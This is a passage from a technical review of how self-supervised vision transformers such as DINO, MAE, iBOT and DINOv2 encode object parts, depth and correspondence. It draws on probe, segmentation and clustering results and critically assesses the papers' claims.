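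| MAE | 28.5 | – | 37.1 | – | 13.8 | – |
| CAE | 58.0 | – | 57.0 | – | 46.0 | – |
| iBOT | 49.3 | 31.2 | 59.2 | 41.5 | 53.2 | 55.8 |

The drop across the projection head is the best evidence for the part-to-whole account, because the network and the images stay the same. MoCo v3's score on bird parts falls from 50.8 before the head to 28.4 after it, and the scores for DINO and iBOT fall by similar amounts. All three networks get better at retrieving whole objects after the head, so the head does not simply destroy information. DeiT scores 35.0 on bird parts, which is closer to MoCo v3's score after the head than before it, as expected if DeiT's encoder itself does what the head does in the other networks.

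Zhu and colleagues then trained linear probes on the class token and attentive probes on the patch tokens to classify the same enlarged patches. The scores are the percentages of patches classified correctly.

| Encoder | Bird parts, linear | Bird parts, attentive | Human parts, linear | Human parts, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (labels) | 90.9 | 92.9 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 93.8 | 96.0 | 92.4 | 95.3 |
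| DINO | 93.2 | 95.2 | 91.7 | 94.5 |
| BEiT | 55.4 | 86.5 | 69.3 | 86.5 |
| MAE | 86.9 | 92.8 | 88.0 | 93.9 |
| CAE | 89.5 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 95.5 |
| iBOT | 93.8 | 95.8 | 92.1 | 95.1 |

On ImageNet classification, a linear probe on DeiT scores 81.8%, ahead of iBOT at 79.5% and MoCo v3 at 76.2%. On object parts, all three networks trained to match crops score higher than DeiT. BEiT scores 31 points higher on birds with the attentive probe than with the linear one, so its linear score there is low mostly because the linear probe reads the class token, which BEiT's training loss never uses directly.

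The segmentation test applies the 1×1 convolution from the previous section to the patch tokens of whole photographs. Zhu and colleagues ran it on the 209 part classes of ADE20K-Part, the 193 of Pascal-Part, and the 19 human parts and garments of LIP. They also ran it on the whole objects that the ADE20K and Pascal parts belong to. Scores are mIoU, in percent.

| Encoder | ADE20K objects | ADE20K parts | Pascal objects | Pascal parts | LIP parts |
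|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (labels) | 52.6 | 27.3 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 41.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 50.2 | 27.1 | 89.4 | 27.1 | 41.9 |
| DINO | 50.8 | 28.9 | 88.0 | 27.8 | 41.0 |
| BEiT | 28.6 | 18.6 | 56.4 | 14.8 | 27.2 |
| MAE | 41.0 | 26.3 | 76.1 | 24.3 | 38.2 |
| CAE | 47.4 | 28.4 | 83.3 | 27.8 | 43.7 |
| iBOT | 55.2 | 32.2 | 92.1 | 30.7 | 44.6 |

DeiT scores higher than DINO on ADE20K's objects but lower on their parts. Its lead is smaller on all 150 ADE20K classes, which include things without labelled parts (34.9 to 34.5). iBOT scores highest of all the networks on all three part datasets.

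### How much the comparison supports

Zhu and colleagues conclude that most of the self-supervised methods beat the supervised one, DeiT, at recognising parts. Their retrieval results support this, with four of the six methods ahead of DeiT by 7.7 to 23 points. The segmentation results are much more even, with DeiT winning nine of its 18 comparisons with self-supervised networks on parts. MoCo v3 is slightly behind DeiT on ADE20K-Part and Pascal-Part, and DINO is behind DeiT on LIP.

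Six of the 18 margins are below one point. Zhu and colleagues give a single score per network, with no repeated runs or error bars, so there is no direct way to tell whether a margin of 0.3 would hold up in a repeat. They did vary the probe's learning rate on LIP. Every network did worse at the lowest rate, but across the other rates MAE scored between 38.2 and 38.8 and CAE between 43.7 and 44.3. DINO stayed behind DeiT at every rate, so that small gap is probably not due to the choice of learning rate. However, this test doesn't measure variation between training runs of the encoders. With only one encoder per method, a high score for DINO could reflect either a better method or a lucky run.

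Self-supervised networks compare better with DeiT on parts than on objects. On ADE20K, MAE's score is 78% of DeiT's for objects and 96% for parts, while DINO's is 97% for objects and 106% for parts. The ratio is higher for parts in 11 of the 12 pairs that the table allows, all except BEiT on Pascal. Ratios are safer to compare here than differences in points because every network scores lower on parts, which alone would shrink the gaps.

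Some of the paper's summaries overstate its results. It calls iBOT the best network at part retrieval, but on birds CAE scores 58.0 to iBOT's 49.3, and MoCo v3 also scores higher than iBOT. It also says CAE beats DeiT by large margins on all three segmentation datasets, but the margin on Pascal-Part is 0.4.

The retrieval and classification tests are also limited because they use enlarged patches instead of tokens from whole photographs. Zhu and colleagues chose this design to stop attention from bringing information about the rest of the bird into the vector for a beak. It does prevent this, but it tests whether the network recognises a picture of a beak, which a network could do well without marking the beak in its tokens for a whole bird. They argue that enlarged parts are familiar input, since training crops are enlarged in the same way. Small parts may still fall outside the training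 range. A square of 100 × 100 pixels covers 5% of a 500 × 400 photograph, and DeiT and MoCo v3 never trained on crops smaller than 8% of an image.

The classification test is also easy because it has only four classes for birds and three for people, and parts such as an eye and a leg differ in colour and texture. The comparison includes no untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the 90% is due to training.

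### What the training task leaves to the encoder

Whether a method is classed as "part-to-whole" or "part-to-part" predicts little about its score. BEiT, MAE and CAE all fill in hidden patches, but their Pascal-Part scores range from 14.8 to 27.8, a much wider gap than the one between DeiT and DINO. BEiT and CAE even predict the same kind of code. One difference is that BEiT's encoder makes the prediction itself, while CAE passes the visible patches' vectors to separate modules that fill in the rest.

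This resembles the contrast between DeiT and MoCo v3. In both cases, parts are easier to read when a separate module, discarded later, does the last stage of the training task. This is only a conjecture because it is based on a few networks that differ in many other ways, but later work on MAE gives it some support.

Comparing DINO with iBOT comes closer to isolating one change, since iBOT keeps DINO's loss and adds a loss on masked patches, though the two also use different crop sizes. iBOT scores 3.3 points higher on ADE20K's parts and 4.4 points higher on its objects. Masking in this form seems to improve patch tokens in general, so iBOT's lead is not good evidence that masking favours parts.

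MAE also does much better at locating parts. Zhu and colleagues trained a single linear layer to locate human joints in photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. MAE reached an average precision of 23.6, against 17.5 for CAE, 16.6 for DINO, 15.5 for iBOT and 6.8 for DeiT. They suggest that MAE learns low- and middle-level features by predicting colours, and that these features help with locating joints but not with naming regions. Their retrieval examples fit this explanation, since patches with similar MAE features often share a hue but not a meaning.

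*Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* looks for another cause by computing the main directions of variation among patch tokens and checking whether they respond in the same way to photographs and synthetic noise. In every masked method tested, the directions that responded most alike encoded whether a patch was on the left or right, or at the top or bottom. DINO and a later version of DeiT showed no such pattern. These directions can't be the main reason for MAE's low probe scores, because a linear probe can give them little weight and iBOT has them too.

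### DINOv3 and other recent networks

The seven encoders date from 2020 to 2022, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Siméoni and colleagues trained linear probes on the last-layer patch tokens of DINOv3 and several other large networks. The table gives mIoU on ADE20K, Cityscapes (street scenes) and Pascal VOC (objects), and depth error on NYUv2 (indoor scenes). SigLIP 2 and PEcore learned to match images with captions, while the others trained on images alone.

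| Network | ADE20K | Cityscapes | VOC | NYUv2 depth error (lower is better) | SPair keypoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 55.9 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 0.309 | 58.7 |
| DINOv2 | 49.5 | 75.6 | 83.1 | 0.372 | 56.1 |
| Franca | 46.3 | 68.7 | 82.9 | 0.445 | 51.0 |
| Web-DINO | 42.7 | 68.3 | 76.1 | 0.466 | 32.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 42.7 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 0.494 | 42.6 |
| PEcore | 38.9 | 61.1 | 69.2 | 0.590 | 23.1 |

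DINOv3 scored 55.9 on ADE20K, while iBOT scored 38.3 on the same 150 classes in 2023. DINOv3 has about 80 times as many weights and far more training images, so the difference is weak evidence about the training task. Gram anchoring, the step that preserves similarities between patches, can be compared more cleanly because it was added to the same network. It raised the ADE20K score from 50.3 to as much as 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell by no more than 0.3 points. A training term that acts on the relations between patches can therefore make regions much easier to read without improving how well the network names the main object.

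These probes predict whole objects, surfaces and depth, and none of them uses part labels. The SPair column comes closest to testing parts. It gives the percentage of labelled points on one object that the network matches, within a set distance, to the same point on a different object of the same class. The matching uses only the similarity of patch tokens, without a probe. Web-DINO has 7 billion weights, like DINOv3, and equals SigLIP 2 on ADE20K, but it matches only 32.2% of the points. Scale alone does not seem to produce tokens that match from one car to another, and a network's score on whole objects is a poor predictor of how well its tokens match.

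*Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025) applies one part-discovery method to three networks and compares the groups it finds with the part labels in PartImageNet. Agreement with the labels, measured by normalised mutual information, is 55.1% for DINOv2, 33.2% for CLIP, which learned from captions, and 17.2% for SAM, which learned to segment objects from masks. The ranking is less clear by the adjusted Rand index, another measure of agreement, on which DINOv2 leads CLIP by only 73.3% to 72.9%.

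The largest recent comparison on part labels covers only people. In *Sapiens2*, Khirodkar, Wen and colleagues (2026) froze a range of networks and trained a small decoder, not strictly linear, on each to segment 29 classes, mostly body parts. The first Sapiens networks were trained mainly as masked autoencoders on photographs of people, and Sapiens2 adds a DINO-style loss on the class token.

| Network | Training task | Weights (billions) | Body parts, mIoU |
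|---|---|---|---|
| Sapiens-1B | Masked pixels | 1.17 | 61.4 |
| Sapiens-2B | Masked pixels | 2.16 | 65.1 |
| DINOv2 | Crops and masked patches | 1.14 | 62.7 |
| DINOv3-B | Crops and masked patches | 0.11 | 62.6 |
| DINOv3-7B | Crops and masked patches | 6.71 | 67.6 |
| Sapiens2-0.8B | Masked pixels and crops | 0.82 | 66.9 |
| Sapiens2-1B | Masked pixels and crops | 1.46 | 65.2 |
| Sapiens2-5B | Masked pixels and crops | 5.07 | 69.6 |

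Combining the two tasks gives the best result, as it did with iBOT. Sapiens2-1B scores 3.8 points higher than Sapiens-1B, but Khirodkar and colleagues also changed the architecture and enlarged the training set to a billion images, so the added loss may account for only part of the gain. The smaller Sapiens2-0.8B scores 1.7 points higher than Sapiens2-1B, which is another reason not to give much weight to gaps of a point or two.

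### Whether MAE is still weak

Sapiens-1B scores within 1.3 points of DINOv2, a general-purpose network of about the same size. In the 2023 comparison, MAE trailed iBOT by 6.4 points on human parts. Sapiens benefits from training only on photographs of people and from a decoder that can extract information a linear probe cannot. DINOv3-B scores higher than Sapiens-1B with a tenth of the weights, although it was trained to reproduce the outputs of the 7-billion-weight version.

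The training images may matter a good deal. Zhu and colleagues also tested a variant of MAE trained on COCO, which contains many people. It scored 45.9 on LIP, compared with 38.2 for the standard MAE and 44.6 for iBOT. The variant also processes longer sequences of patches, so its higher score cannot be attributed to the images alone.

For whole objects, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, separated the effect of the data from that of the method. They trained MAE's original design on 2 billion web images, and a linear probe on ADE20K still reached only 37.2. Pixio, a redesigned version trained on the same images, reached 46.8.

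The size of the hidden blocks bears on the part-to-part account. MAE hides single patches, which the network can often fill in by copying from neighboring patches. Hiding blocks of 2 × 2 patches makes copying harder, and this change alone raised the ADE20K score by 6.0 points in a smaller experiment. Blocks of 8 × 8 did badly because the network could no longer predict what was missing.

The other change, using a decoder with 32 layers instead of 8, raised the score from 35.8 to 40.4. Yang and colleagues suspect that MAE's original decoder is too weak to reconstruct pixels, so the encoder's last layers do some of that work. Consistent with this, they found that MAE's most useful features lie well before its final layer, but the probes in the 2023 comparison read only the encoder's output. Their explanation fits the conjecture above that parts are easier to read when a discarded module does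 the last stage of the task.

The released version of Pixio scores 50.2 on ADE20K, nearly matching the 50.3 of a somewhat larger DINOv3 network, while the original MAE scores 35.2. Replacing the linear probe with a DPT decoder raises the original MAE only to 37.6, so its main problem here, as with depth, is not linear readability. Predicting pixels can therefore produce patch tokens from which objects are easy to read, as it does in Pixio. Yang and colleagues did not test Pixio on part labels, so it is unknown whether the same holds for parts such as wheels and beaks.

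Scores for the original MAE also vary widely between papers. *MoSiC* (2025) reports 5.8 on ADE20K for a linear layer on the Base-size MAE, while Zhu and colleagues report 27.1. In depth probing on NYUv2, Siméoni and colleagues report an error of 0.372 for a DINOv2 network, and Yang and colleagues report 0.560 for the same network. Differences this large must come mostly from how each group set up and trained its probe, so MAE's rank within a single paper is more reliable than a comparison of its scores from different papers.

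## Which layers hold parts and geometry

A probe on a network's last layer can underrate the network if parts are easier to read from earlier layers, as Yang and colleagues suspected of MAE. In *Teaching Matters* (2023), Walmer, Suri and colleagues tested all 12 layers of six networks for information about whole images, objects, parts and single points. Plotting the score against the layer number gives a layer curve.

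To make a layer curve with linear probes, a researcher stores the tokens after every layer and fits a new probe on each layer's tokens. The probes should all use the same photographs, labels and amount of training. The researcher should tune the learning rate separately for each layer, because the numbers in the tokens can grow or shrink with depth.

The curve shows how easily a weighted sum recovers the property at each layer. Where it falls, the information may still be there in another form. Because each layer has its own probe, the curve doesn't show whether "wheel" keeps the same direction from one layer to the next. If layers 8, 9 and 10 score 80.1, 80.3 and 80.2, there is little reason to call layer 9 the best, since repeating the experiment could easily move the peak.

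The random-weight control should be measured at every layer. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) does this for a vision transformer trained with labels. On the untrained copy, the linear probe's average depth error stayed at about 1.1 metres at every layer. On the trained network, it fell to 0.875 metres at layer 8. The untrained copy already did better than always guessing the average depth, so only the difference between the two networks' errors is evidence of learning. By the paper's figures, that difference is about 18% of the untrained network's error, although the paper reports 23%. The best layer also depended on the probe, as an MLP did best at layer 6. At layer 12, the MLP's error was 1.26 metres, worse than a linear probe on the untrained network. The paper attributes this to overfitting.

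### Parts and points across the layers

Walmer and colleagues compared Base-size networks trained with labels, with captions (CLIP), and without either (DINO, MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT). For parts, they used clustering instead of linear probes. They took the outlined parts in PartImageNet, averaged the tokens that overlapped each outline, and sorted the resulting vectors into clusters with k-means. This method assigns every vector to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats. The score is cluster purity:

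$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} \max_{c}\, n_{kc}$$

Here $n$ is the number of vectors and $n_{kc}$ is the number in cluster $k$ with part label $c$. A cluster of seven wheels and three windows contributes 7 of a possible 10.

Part purity generally rose with depth and peaked around layers 9 to 11. BEiT peaked earlier, probably because its last layers act as a decoder, whereas MAE has a separate one. The network trained with labels scored highest on parts, followed closely by DINO and MoCo v3, which both beat CLIP. MAE and BEiT scored lowest, but they trailed the others by much less than they did on whole objects.

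This ranking is less favourable to self-supervised training than Zhu and colleagues' ranking, in which several self-supervised networks beat DeiT on parts. But Walmer and colleagues used a different supervised network, trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k before ImageNet, so its training used more images and more labels than that of DINO or MoCo v3. Their test is also easier than segmentation, because the annotators' outlines give each part's location and the network only has to produce similar vectors for parts with the same label.

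Objects separate from their background well before the layers where part purity peaks. Walmer and colleagues thresholded the attention maps and compared them with the true object outlines. The overlap levelled off around layers 3 to 6 in all six networks. They reported only the best attention head at each layer, so the result applies to individual heads and not to the tokens as a whole.

For single points, they used the SPair test, which matches a labelled point on one object to the same point on another by similarity alone. Yu, Franzen and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on ten networks in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026). The table shows the layer at which each network matched the most points.

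| Network | Walmer and colleagues, Base (12 layers) | Yu and colleagues, Base (12 layers) | Yu and colleagues, Large (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 9 | 9 | 17 |
| CLIP | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| MoCo v3 | 9 | 10 | – |
| DINO | 9 | 9 | – |
| MAE | 11 | 12 | 17 |
| iBOT | – | 12 | 24 |
| DINOv2 | – | 11 | 21 |
| DINOv3 | – | 11 | 22 |

Accuracy differs between the two studies. DINO matched 28.3% of the points in the first and 35.5% in the second. But the best layer for each network never differs by more than one, so it seems more reproducible than the accuracy. In iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3, the networks that people now use most, the best layer is at or near the end rather than in the middle.

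### Keys, queries, values and tokens

Yu and colleagues also compared the tokens at every layer with the keys, queries and values that attention computes from them, and found that tokens did best in most networks. Earlier work had favoured keys for matching points, but Yu and colleagues note that it had tested only DINO, on 360 pairs of images.

MAE is the main exception. In the Large size, its values matched 49.4% of the points, while its tokens matched only 24.5%. The values scored slightly higher than iBOT's best result of 49.0%. Someone who looked only at the token scores would wrongly conclude that MAE has little information about corresponding parts.

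The reason is probably how the test compares vectors. A layer rescales each incoming token, then applies a linear map to compute its values. Apart from the rescaling, a linear probe on the tokens can therefore compute anything that a linear probe on the values can. Matching by similarity has no trained weights, so a few strong but irrelevant features can outweigh the useful ones. MAE's tokens have such features, including the left-right and top-bottom directions mentioned in the previous section, and the value map may give them less weight.

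In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues clustered patches from many photographs into 27 groups and matched the groups to the 27 classes of an everyday-scenes dataset. The best layer was again usually before the last. They also measured how far a patch's group depends on its position in the image:

$$\text{positional effect} = \frac{I(P;C)}{H(C)}$$

$I(P;C)$ is the information that position $P$ gives about group $C$, and $H(C)$ is the total uncertainty about the group. The ground-truth classes have some positional effect too, because sky is usually at the top. Across all networks, layers and types of vector, the strength of the positional effect had a correlation of −0.59 with segmentation quality. In DINOv3-Large, patches near the top and bottom edges formed groups that the evaluation matched to "ceiling" and "floor", whatever the photograph showed.

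This experiment doesn't measure linear readability either, because a linear probe can learn to ignore position, whereas k-means groups patches by whatever varies most. Low scores may also mean that the groups are finer than the labels. When Yu and colleagues raised the number of groups to 97, iBOT-Large separated eyes, noses and ears, and this separation would count as an error if the label were "animal".

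### Three readouts of depth

*Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* is the most detailed study of geometry across layers. Its depth comparison, described earlier, applied a linear probe, an MLP and a DPT decoder to the concatenated tokens of layers 6, 12, 18 and 24. The linear probe scored 0.916 on DINOv2 and 0.603 on MAE, while the DPT decoder scored 0.948 and 0.702.

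The MLP takes the same patch vector as input as the linear probe, so its gain estimates how much depth information the vector stores in a nonlinear form. This gain is 0.017 for DINOv2 and 0.036 for MAE. The DPT decoder can also combine patches, and the paper uses its further gain, 0.016 for DINOv2 and 0.063 for MAE, to measure how far depth information is spread across patches. The paper concludes that depth is easy to decode from DINOv2's features but dispersed in MAE's.

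Part of the gap between the linear probe and the DPT decoder may have nothing to do with combining patches, because the decoder is also a larger and more flexible model. DINOv2 also has little room to improve, since its linear probe gets only 8.4% of pixels wrong. The decoder removes 39% of those errors, compared with 25% for MAE. Measured by the share of errors removed, the decoder helps DINOv2 more than MAE, which is the opposite of the paper's ranking.

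### Splitting the probe into directions

The paper then looks inside the linear probe. The probe gives a score to each of a set of depth ranges, such as 256 of them, instead of predicting a single distance. In the Large size, the four joined tokens make a vector $z$ of 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 numbers, so the weight table $W$ has 256 rows and 4,096 columns. Singular value decomposition rewrites this table as a sum of simple parts:

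$$W = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_m \sigma_m\, u_m v_m^\top, \qquad Wz = \sum_m \sigma_m\,(v_m \cdot z)\,u_m$$

Each $v_m$ is a direction in the space of vectors. The probe measures how far $z$ extends along $v_m$, multiplies the result by the strength $\sigma_m$, and adds it to the depth scores in the pattern given by $u_m$. The directions are at right angles to each other and ordered from strongest to weakest.

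To test how many directions the probe needs, the paper keeps the top $k$ and removes everything else from the vector:

$$\tilde z_k = V_k V_k^\top z$$

The columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ strongest directions. For example, suppose a probe computes the two scores $3z_1$ and $z_2$. Its strongest direction is (1, 0), with strength 3. Projecting the vector (2, 1) onto that direction gives (2, 0), which changes the scores from (6, 1) to (6, 0). The first score is still higher, so one direction is enough for this vector if the answer depends only on which score is higher.

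MAE kept over 98% of its full linear score with 32 directions, while DINOv2 needed at least 64. The original probe scored the projected vectors without being retrained, so other directions in the vectors could also contain depth information.

According to the paper, a linear probe gets only coarse depth from MAE, and coarse depth needs few directions. This would explain why the numbers seem to contradict the claim that MAE disperses depth more than DINOv2. The explanation is plausible because the 98% target is a score of about 0.59 for MAE but about 0.90 for DINOv2. In the paper's example images, eight directions from DINOv2 were enough to show the layout of a room, but it took at least 64 from MAE to show basic object boundaries.

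Probes on single layers give better support for the claim about dispersion. In DINOv2, a probe limited to eight directions did almost as well as the full probe until about layer 12, then fell behind. In MAE, it did worse than the full probe from the first layers on. Probes with 64 or 128 directions came close to the full probe at nearly every layer of all three networks, so even DINOv2's depth probe can work with a small fraction of the available dimensions.

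The strongest directions were also reproducible. Across three training runs of DINOv2's probe from random starting points, the subspaces formed by up to 16 of the strongest directions had a similarity above 0.93. Beyond about 64, the directions varied a good deal between runs, so a weak direction from a single run should not be interpreted on its own.

### How much each layer contributes

The joined vector lets one probe draw on several layers at once. To estimate how much it relies on layer $i$, the paper adds up the squared strengths of the directions, weighted by how much of each direction falls in that layer's part of the vector. The formula reduces to something simple:

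$$E_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\lVert W \rVert^2}$$

$W_i$ is the block of weights for layer $i$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of squared entries, so $E_i$ is layer $i$'s share of the probe's squared weights.

| Layer | DINOv2 | iBOT | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.2% | 26.9% | 19.5% |
| 12 | 35.8% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| 18 | 36.7% | 22.4% | 32.7% |
| 24 | 10.3% | 22.3% | 19.4% |

DINOv2's probe puts 72.5% of its squared weight on layers 12 and 18, compared with 61.1% for MAE and 50.8% for iBOT. An even split would give 50%. The paper describes iBOT and MAE as close to even, which fits iBOT, but MAE is about halfway between iBOT and DINOv2.

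These shares are weak evidence about where depth is stored. If the four layers' tokens differ in scale, a layer with larger values needs smaller weights to have the same effect. Layers also repeat much of each other's information, and a probe can divide its weight between two redundant layers in many ways. Training a separate probe on each layer avoids both problems.

### Surface normals, depth and object classes

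Separate linear probes on DINOv2-Large predicted surface normals best from layer 18 of 24, depth from layer 21 and object classes, in a 40-class segmentation task, from layer 24. All the probes used the same dataset of indoor photographs, so differences between photographs can't explain the order.

*Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* places the peak for geometry in DINOv2's "intermediate layers" in its abstract and "middle layers" in its list of contributions. Layers 18 and 21 are three-quarters and seven-eighths of the way through the network, so "late, but before the end" would be more accurate. DINOv2-Large also matched the most points at layer 21 in the test by Yu and colleagues.

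The order may not hold for other networks. In MAE and iBOT, normals again peaked earlier than the other properties, but the peaks for depth and object classes were not sharply separated. The paper also divides each curve by its own maximum before comparing them. This makes the peaks easy to see but hides the absolute size of the differences, so it is unclear how much a user loses by choosing the wrong layer.

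The order may arise because a surface normal depends mostly on the shape of a small region, whereas the distance to a plain wall depends on the rest of the room. Naming the wall also requires context, and categories that apply across many rooms. This would explain why probes for depth and classes do better on later layers, which have mixed more of the image into each token. The experiment does not test this explanation and includes no probe for parts.

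### Why the last layers get worse

The subspace paper explains the late decline in geometry as a shift towards semantics, in which the last layers describe what things are at the expense of their exact shape and position. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the cause is a mismatch between the network's training images and the images used for the probe.

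Researchers trained linear classifiers on the class token at every layer of a Base-size vision transformer trained with labels. On photographs of flowers, late layers did well. On small photographs with added noise, the middle layers did better and performance declined in the last ones. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset and repeated the test, the decline disappeared and the last layer did best.

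Fine-tuning removes the mismatch between images, but it also trains the last layer to predict the same classes as the probe. The last layer could therefore become the best even if unfamiliar images had not caused the decline. A cleaner test would continue a network's label-free training on the new images and then repeat the probes. The decline should shrink if unfamiliar images cause it and remain if the training task does.

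The larger study by Odonnat and colleagues, described in the section on how probes work, extends the argument to DINOv2 and DINOv3. Across 18 datasets, choosing the best layer and module instead of the final output helped more on harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Much of this correlation may follow from how the study defines a hard dataset, which is one where the usual probe makes many errors. A probe that makes few errors has little room to improve.

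For DINOv2-Large, the best choice raised accuracy from 97.4% to 98.4% on satellite images and from 44.3% to 48.9% on infographics. The gain on infographics is larger in points, but it removes only 8% of the errors, against 38% for satellite images. The tests with blurred and noisy photographs are better evidence because they hold the classes fixed. In those tests, the best layer moved earlier as the damage increased. Odonnat and colleagues describe their findings as "observational, not causal", a weaker claim than the earlier paper's statement that mismatch is the primary cause.

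Neither explanation covers all the results. Mismatch between images cannot be the whole reason depth becomes harder to read in DINOv2's last layers. If those layers simply handled indoor photographs badly, object classes should become harder to read there too, but they are easiest to read at layer 24. A shift towards semantics does not explain why late layers got worse on noisy photographs in the tests by Odonnat and colleagues, which covered only classification, a semantic task.

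Both results would make sense if the last layers specialise in performing the training task on the training images. They could then lose information about depth because the task does not require it in that form, and do badly on noisy images because training never adapted them to such noise. Yu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. CLIP and the network trained with labels, which both learned to describe whole images, declined more after their best layer for matching points than most of the self-supervised networks did. iBOT, whose loss also acts on individual patches at the last layer, was still improving at that layer. But DINOv2 and DINOv3 also have a patch loss and peak slightly earlier, so a patch loss alone does not prevent a decline.

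A drop at the end of a curve can also be an artefact of how researchers extract the vectors. Vision transformers usually apply a final normalisation, which rescales each token and its individual dimensions. In the clustering experiment by Yu and colleagues, including this step raised DINOv3-Base's last-layer score by 15.3 points and lowered MoCo v3's by 6.4 points. Linear probes should be less sensitive to the normalisation because they can learn a separate weight for each dimension, but papers that compare last layers should still state whether they include it.

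### The same surface from another viewpoint

A good depth score from one photograph does not show that a network has a three-dimensional model of the scene. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) distinguished the ability to describe the visible surface in one image from the ability to describe the same surface consistently from different viewpoints. DINOv2 did best on depth and surface normals, with the image generator Stable Diffusion a close second. But this and later studies found that such networks' descriptions are often inconsistent across views.

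Encoding geometry can conflict with matching parts across images. As a camera moves around a car, the front wheel's distance and angle to the camera change, so a token that encodes them accurately must change too. But matching the wheel between photographs works best when the token stays the same. Matching by overall similarity may therefore fail partly because the network encodes view-dependent geometry well.

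In *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Marks and Cheng (2024) tested 22 self-supervised networks on both kinds of task. For depth, they trained a DPT decoder on layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of the vision transformers. For consistency, they matched points between two views of the same scene or object, up to 120 degrees apart. The scores below are the percentages of predictions within a set tolerance. MaskFeat hides patches as MAE does, but predicts the directions of edges in them instead of their colours.

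| Network | Depth in scenes | Matching in scenes | Depth of objects | Matching on objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 80.1 | 25.0 | 51.1 | 3.1 |
| DINO | 79.4 | 24.4 | 47.8 | 2.6 |
| iBOT | 81.3 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 3.1 |
| MaskFeat | 80.4 | 27.9 | 49.5 | 2.1 |

iBOT has the best depth score in scenes and the worst matching score, so one is a poor guide to the other. The large difference between the depth and matching columns is harder to interpret. The tolerances measure different things, and depth had a trained decoder while matching had no training at all. A trained readout might find consistent information that similarity misses, in the same way that a linear probe on MAE's tokens can ignore features that spoil its matches.

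*Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) partly tests this. It trains a probe that combines several views through attention and must predict all surface normals in one shared coordinate frame, instead of relative to each camera. With DINOv2's frozen vectors, the predicted surfaces still had visible artefacts and disagreed between views. Vectors from the paper's own network, which was adapted for consistency across views, gave smoother surfaces that agreed better. DINOv2's matches also drifted to different places on the object as the viewpoint changed.

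This drift is compatible with DINOv2's good results on SPair, because a match on SPair only has to be the same part on a different car. Matching across views requires the same physical point on the same car, and a token that encodes only "front wheel" could match the wheel on the wrong side.

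## Finding parts by grouping patches

Researchers can also look for parts without outlining any in advance. They collect patch tokens from many photographs, group them by similarity, and look at where each group appears in the images. If one group consistently covers the wheels, the tokens separate wheels from the rest of the car.

### Clustering the patches of a frozen network

The usual method is k-means, which Walmer and colleagues applied to parts that annotators had outlined. Here it sorts single patches. Given the tokens $h_1, \dots, h_n$, it looks for $k$ centres $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that minimise the total squared distance from each token to its nearest centre:

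$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \lVert h_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

Suppose we take one wheel patch and one window patch from each of two cars, A and B, and each patch's token has two numbers. The wheel tokens are (4, 0) and (6, 0), and the window tokens are (0, 3) and (0, 5). Both cluster centres start on the wheel tokens.

| Step | Group 1 | Group 2 | Centres | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign patches | Wheel A, both windows | Wheel B | (4, 0) and (6, 0) | 66 |
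| Move centres | Wheel A, both windows | Wheel B | (1.33, 2.67) and (6, 0) | 23.3 |
| Reassign and move | Both windows | Both wheels | (0, 4) and (5, 0) | 4 |

After that the groups stop changing, with wheels in one and windows in the other. Now suppose someone photographed car A at dusk, and each token has a third number for the lighting, 10 for car A and 0 for car B. Grouping by part now gives $J = 104$ and grouping by photograph gives $J = 43$, so minimizing $J$ groups the patches by photograph. A linear probe could remove the effect of lighting by giving the third number a weight of zero.

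Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors*, found that the largest differences among DINO's vectors often do correspond to parts, once the background is out of the way. Their method has four steps:

1. Cluster the vectors of all patches from all the images together.
2. For each cluster in each image, average the attention that the class token pays to its patches. Clusters that receive enough attention in enough of the images count as foreground.
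3. Cluster the foreground patches again, into as many groups as the user wants parts.
4. Adjust the edges of the resulting regions to the colours in the image.

The method doesn't train the network or use labels. Given one picture of a bicycle and one of a unicycle, it found the tyres, spokes, frame and saddle in both.

Amir and colleagues also compared DINO with a supervised transformer of the same design, trained on the same images. They took 50 photographs of five kinds of animal and projected the last-layer vectors of both networks onto a plane. DINO's patches gathered mainly by body part, with different species mixed together, while the supervised network's patches gathered by species. This fits the retrieval results of Zhu and colleagues, in which DINO found matching parts better than DeiT did. However, the plot covers only 50 photographs, and a score is needed to support claims about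 how good the groups are.

### Scoring groups against labelled parts

Groups have no names, so scoring them requires first matching them to parts. One-to-one matching pairs each part with at most one group. Many-to-one matching gives each group the label of the part it overlaps most, so several groups can share a label.

Two common scores need no matching. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much the groups $G$ reveal about the part labels $Y$, relative to the uncertainty in both:

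$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(G;Y)}{H(G) + H(Y)}$$

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of patches. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that share both a group and a label, $A$ the number that share a label, $B$ the number that share a group, and $N$ the number of all pairs. Random groups of the same sizes would give $S$ an average value of $AB/N$, and the index corrects for this:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - AB/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - AB/N}$$

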